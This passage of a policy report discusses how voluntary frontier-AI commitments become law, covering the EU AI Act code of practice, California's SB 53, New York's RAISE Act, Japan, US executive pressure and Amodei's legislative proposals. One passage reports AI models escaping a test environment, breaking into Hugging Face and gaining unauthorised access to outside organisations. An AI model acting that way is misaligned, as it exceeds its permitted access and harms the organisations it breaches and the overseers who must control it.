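| Start-up | $2 million | 10% | 0 |
| Growing firm | $20 million | 1% | 0 |
| Mid-sized developer | $100 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Leading laboratory | $10 billion | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Without a threshold, the report is 5,000 times as great a burden for the start-up as for the laboratory. A threshold spares the start-up the whole cost, and the public still gets reports from the companies that train the most capable models.

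The French results suggest that the level of the threshold also matters. If it were $3 million, a firm that raised its spending from $2.9 million to $3 million would face a new cost of $200,000, twice the increase in its spending, and might sensibly decide to stay below the threshold. At $100 million, the same cost would be 0.2 per cent of spending and would hardly affect a firm's plans.

More demanding duties bring the problem back. If the text also required an independent evaluation costing $5 million, a company that reached the $100 million threshold would suddenly have to spend another 5 per cent. A drafter could phase in the duty or have a public testing body do a company's first evaluation for free.

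Delay costs the leading laboratory far more than paperwork does. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a four-week delay would cost $280 million, or 1,400 times as much as the report. When such a company objects to a code, the drafter should give much more weight to its objections about delay than to those about paperwork.

Spending is also an imperfect guide to danger. A small team can download a capable open-weight model and train it further for a few thousand dollars. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits for frontier developers, covers companies that significantly extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch. For discrimination, the number of people affected matters more than the size of the developer. A ten-person company that sells a hiring tool to a thousand employers could do more harm than a large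 laboratory that uses its model only internally. A text that covers both danger and discrimination therefore needs a capability test for danger and a measure of use for discrimination.

### Where the aims conflict

Many measures serve more than one aim. Securing model weights against theft protects a company's investment and keeps dangerous models away from criminals. A good incident report helps other developers avoid the same fault, whether it is a security hole or a biased decision. CAIDP, a rights group, also makes a clear safety demand when it calls for the shutdown of systems that evade human control.

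Open weights pose the hardest conflict between safety and innovation. Publishing them helps researchers, small firms and countries that cannot risk depending on an American service, but it also puts the model beyond its developer's control. The G7's ministers want clearer terms for different degrees of openness, which would at least stop people from using one term for different things. Clearer terms won't settle whether a company should publish the weights of a model that can help someone make a virus. Drafters could exempt most models and ask for independent testing only before the release of weights above a stated capability. That would protect most of the benefit, but it would keep the most capable open models from the people who most want them.

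Safety can also conflict with rights. A company that looks for attempts to build weapons has to scan private conversations, most of them innocent. Keeping records of them for only a short time and limiting who can read them would reduce the intrusion, but investigators may later want the records that the company deleted. Rights can also conflict with each other. A developer that wants to find out whether its model treats women or ethnic minorities worse often needs data on people's sex or ethnicity, but privacy law limits how much of that data it can collect.

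## Turning voluntary commitments into law

A law can require a careful developer's rivals to keep the same commitments. Countries can attach a code to a statute, penalise companies that break their own published policies, tell ministries to issue guidance, or join a treaty. In 2026 the US government also showed that it could, without passing a new statute, make a "voluntary" system very hard to refuse.

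### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Because both articles are brief, Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to help companies and experts draw up codes of practice with the details.

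The result was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced ones.

Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55, as Mondaq explains, and the European Commission promised them less paperwork and more predictable enforcement. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must find another way to convince the Commission that they meet them. Companies also had a reason to help finish the code, because Article 56 let the Commission write binding rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

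The Commission recognised the code as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025, according to MLex (2025). Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the first signatories. Anthropic also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro. The code is more detailed than the Act, but that detail makes enforcement predictable, and Meta remained free to comply with the Act in other ways.

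The safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments and the G7 code but is much more exact:

- **Going ahead with a model:** As at Seoul, companies set their own levels of risk and proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable. But they must also send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model.
- **Security:** The G7 code asks for suitable protection of model weights. Signatories of the EU code must specify which kinds of attacker their defences should withstand.
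- **Incidents:** Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health.
- **Independent evaluation:** Outside evaluators must test a model, unless it is similar to one that is already known to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

### The first months of EU enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

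The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of companies as more than 30, so there may have been more than one batch.

Two incidents that summer presented a harder case. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the first incident from a company blog post (reported in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models"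 (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office then found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Under the G7 code, governments would have had to rely on those documents alone.

However, legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. A likely reason is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, when it may have the fewest safeguards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November the Commission was still questioning the two companies, and there is no sign yet of a fine.

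The EU has used the same method for marking AI-generated content, the subject of action 7 of the G7 code. The Act now requires this marking, and a second voluntary code explains how to do it. About 190 organisations had signed that code by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Companies with older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

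Even legally binding deadlines can be delayed. The European Commission reports in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that an amending law has postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027.

### California and New York

California took a different approach in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes much the same approach. The table compares both laws with the EU's rules.

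| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took over 10²⁶ calculations to train | Much the same | Developers of models above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Send it to the AI Office and follow it |
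| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework, which was the easiest Seoul promise to check. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, which settles the dispute over when such a report is due. The law protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks and bars companies from making materially false statements about those risks.

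But California lets developers set the thresholds themselves, so a developer can choose a high one. It can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The New York legislature's original bill would have gone further by banning the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped the ban in the deal that led her to sign the Act in December 2025.

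An early dispute in California shows how much enforcement depends on the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as High, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, such a dispute would have affected only the company's reputation, but now the state's attorney general could sue. That possibility also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

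The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum is 0.01 per cent of revenue for each violation, while the EU's is 3 per cent. A bill that the US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At that rate, the fine for a single violation would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day.

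Federal politicians have tried to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the states kept legislating (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Congress could still override those laws by statute.

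### Japan's law without penalties

Japan led the work on the G7 code, and its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 remains close to the code's voluntary approach. The Act created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. The government must issue guidelines in line with international norms, and companies must cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then advise the companies involved. The Act sets no fines and gives the government no power to block a model.

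This strengthens the role of the Hiroshima principles in Japanese administration but does not bind developers to them. The government had already included the principles in its 2024 guidelines for business.

In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that hosts Grok, to improve its safeguards. The minister for AI, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider legal measures if the company did not act, but those measures would have had to come from another law. Advice may be enough for a Japanese company that deals with the same ministries every year, but a foreign developer with little business in Japan has less to lose by ignoring it.

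### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would bind governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. Its 18 national signatories include Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU has also signed, so every G7 member has signed either directly or through the EU.

A signature only shows that a government intends to join. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It did not yet have enough ratifications in March 2026.

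The convention defines an AI system in nearly the same way as the OECD's Principles and has similar provisions on transparency, accountability and safety. It also requires governments to make remedies available to people whose rights AI systems have violated. Rights groups see the lack of such a requirement as the most important omission from the G7 code.

The convention has wide exemptions, however. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research is mostly exempt until a system is available for use. Governments can also choose to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore ratify the convention and still rely largely on voluntary codes to govern frontier developers.

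### American pressure without a statute

In early June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Governments first obtained this kind of access through the voluntary testing deal at Bletchley. The order expressly did not create a licensing system, and Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without authority from Congress.

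Events soon made the word "voluntary" less convincing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models from everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company objected to making such vetting permanent, according to RANE (2026).

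Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The description is fair because a company that has seen the government shut down a rival's product can hardly treat the next request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument.

This pressure changed two release decisions within three weeks, which no voluntary code is known to have done. But the government did not publish the framework it finished in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner still could not tell which models it covered. Without seeing the framework, developers cannot prepare for its tests, and the public cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI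 model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of its models. That suspicion would have been much easier to confirm or dismiss if the government had published its criteria.

The White House returned to an openly voluntary approach on 29 September with its Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine also reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

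### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on 30 November that this was not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five elements for legislation on frontier AI, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
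2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
4. A much stronger model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put this at 60 to 90 days.
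5. The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei prefers to do this by blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than by capping computing power, according to Parekh.

The first three proposals build on voluntary practices. Companies already publish risk assessments and admit outside testers, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. The last two would go well beyond the Seoul promise to stop, because a public agency would decide when a company had to wait.

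Amodei's main argument, which Stanton quotes, is that a single company that skipped precautions could endanger everyone, even if all the others took them. Anthropic's own conduct supports this argument. The company now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving future models, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei proposes for all companies. A competing company can wait longer without falling behind only if its rivals have to wait too.

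The weakest part of the plan is the power to block training. "Unacceptable risk" is as vague as the G7 code's "unreasonable risks", and an official would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, which is sensible after what happened to Anthropic in June. But even a fair process needs a test for when officials should block training. The plan also would not bind Chinese developers. To address this, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from them and protecting American models from theft, so the safety plan depends on export controls working.

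OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called the same day for shared limits on the capability of superintelligence, but Parekh notes that they proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) says that Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about a bill that Anthropic had reportedly drafted, which treated models above 10²⁵ calculations as frontier models.

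Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company's motives are a poor guide to a rule's effects, and the five proposals would affect Anthropic in different ways. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because it has the strongest model to hold back and its rivals could use the time to catch up. A power to block training could help the leading company if officials trusted established laboratories and stopped a newcomer that was about to overtake them.

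Sacks's strongest argument is about the threshold. If a start-up's largest training run uses 10²⁴ calculations and the company doubles this every year, its runs would pass 10²⁵ in a little over three years and 10²⁶ in under seven, perhaps while the company is still small. But lawmakers can solve this by adding a revenue test, as California did, or by using capability thresholds, as Amodei now suggests. Most of the small-business models that Sacks wants to protect would fall outside such a law. The exception would be a dangerous model made by a small developer, which the public would have good reason to want tested.

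Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Liability is useful for ordinary harms because it makes companies pay for their mistakes without officials having to predict them. It works badly for a catastrophe because a company worth $10 billion cannot compensate people for $1 trillion of damage. Amodei wants liability to apply alongside regulation.

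The charge of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason for people outside the laboratories to write the thresholds and choose the evaluators, as Noah (2026) urges in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, but it does little to justify having no law. It is uncertain whether Congress will pass one. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects President Trump to veto it.

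### Signs that a commitment is ready for law

A commitment is easiest to turn into law when people agree on how to measure it and most companies already keep it. The case for making it law is strongest when a single company could do great damage by breaking it. The table applies these criteria to five commitments from the voluntary codes.

| Promise | Is there an agreed way to measure it? | Do most companies keep it? | How costly is a defector? | A sensible next step |
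|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, for whether it exists | Most do | Moderately | Legislate, as California has |
| Mark AI-generated content | Partly. Detection tools make mistakes | Most makers of image and sound models do | Moderately | Legislate, with technical details in a code |
| Report serious incidents | Partly. Definitions and deadlines differ | Unknown, since silence can look like safety | Very | Legislate, and agree on definitions |
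| Let outsiders test before release | Not yet | Some do | Very | Require access now and a pass mark later |
| Stop at a danger threshold | No | Several have weakened the promise | Extremely | Agree on one or two thresholds first |

Two signs that a voluntary commitment should become law, wide compliance and the damage a defector could do, often conflict. A law imposes little burden if companies already keep the promise, but it may also change little. Careful companies have the most trouble keeping a promise alone when a defector could cause a disaster, so wide compliance may never come. For the most dangerous capabilities, lawmakers should give much more weight to the damage a defector could do than to how many companies already comply.

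If a law requires developers to stop at a threshold that nobody can test for, the regulator will either block models by guesswork or never use its power to block them. Until better tests exist, a legislature can still require companies to give evaluators access, keep records and report incidents. Those duties would also produce the evidence needed to set a threshold.

### Reasons to wait

The best reason to wait is that a legislature may write the wrong threshold or test into law. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a threshold based on computing can miss a dangerous model that needed less of it to train, while catching harmless ones. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and fines may discourage honest incident reports.

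Delay is harmful even if a weak code does not become an excuse for inaction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A law that takes three years to pass may arrive several generations of models too late.

Lawmakers can reduce both problems by putting the duty in a statute and the technical detail in a text that is easier to change, as the EU does with its code of practice. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The legislature does not have to follow this advice.
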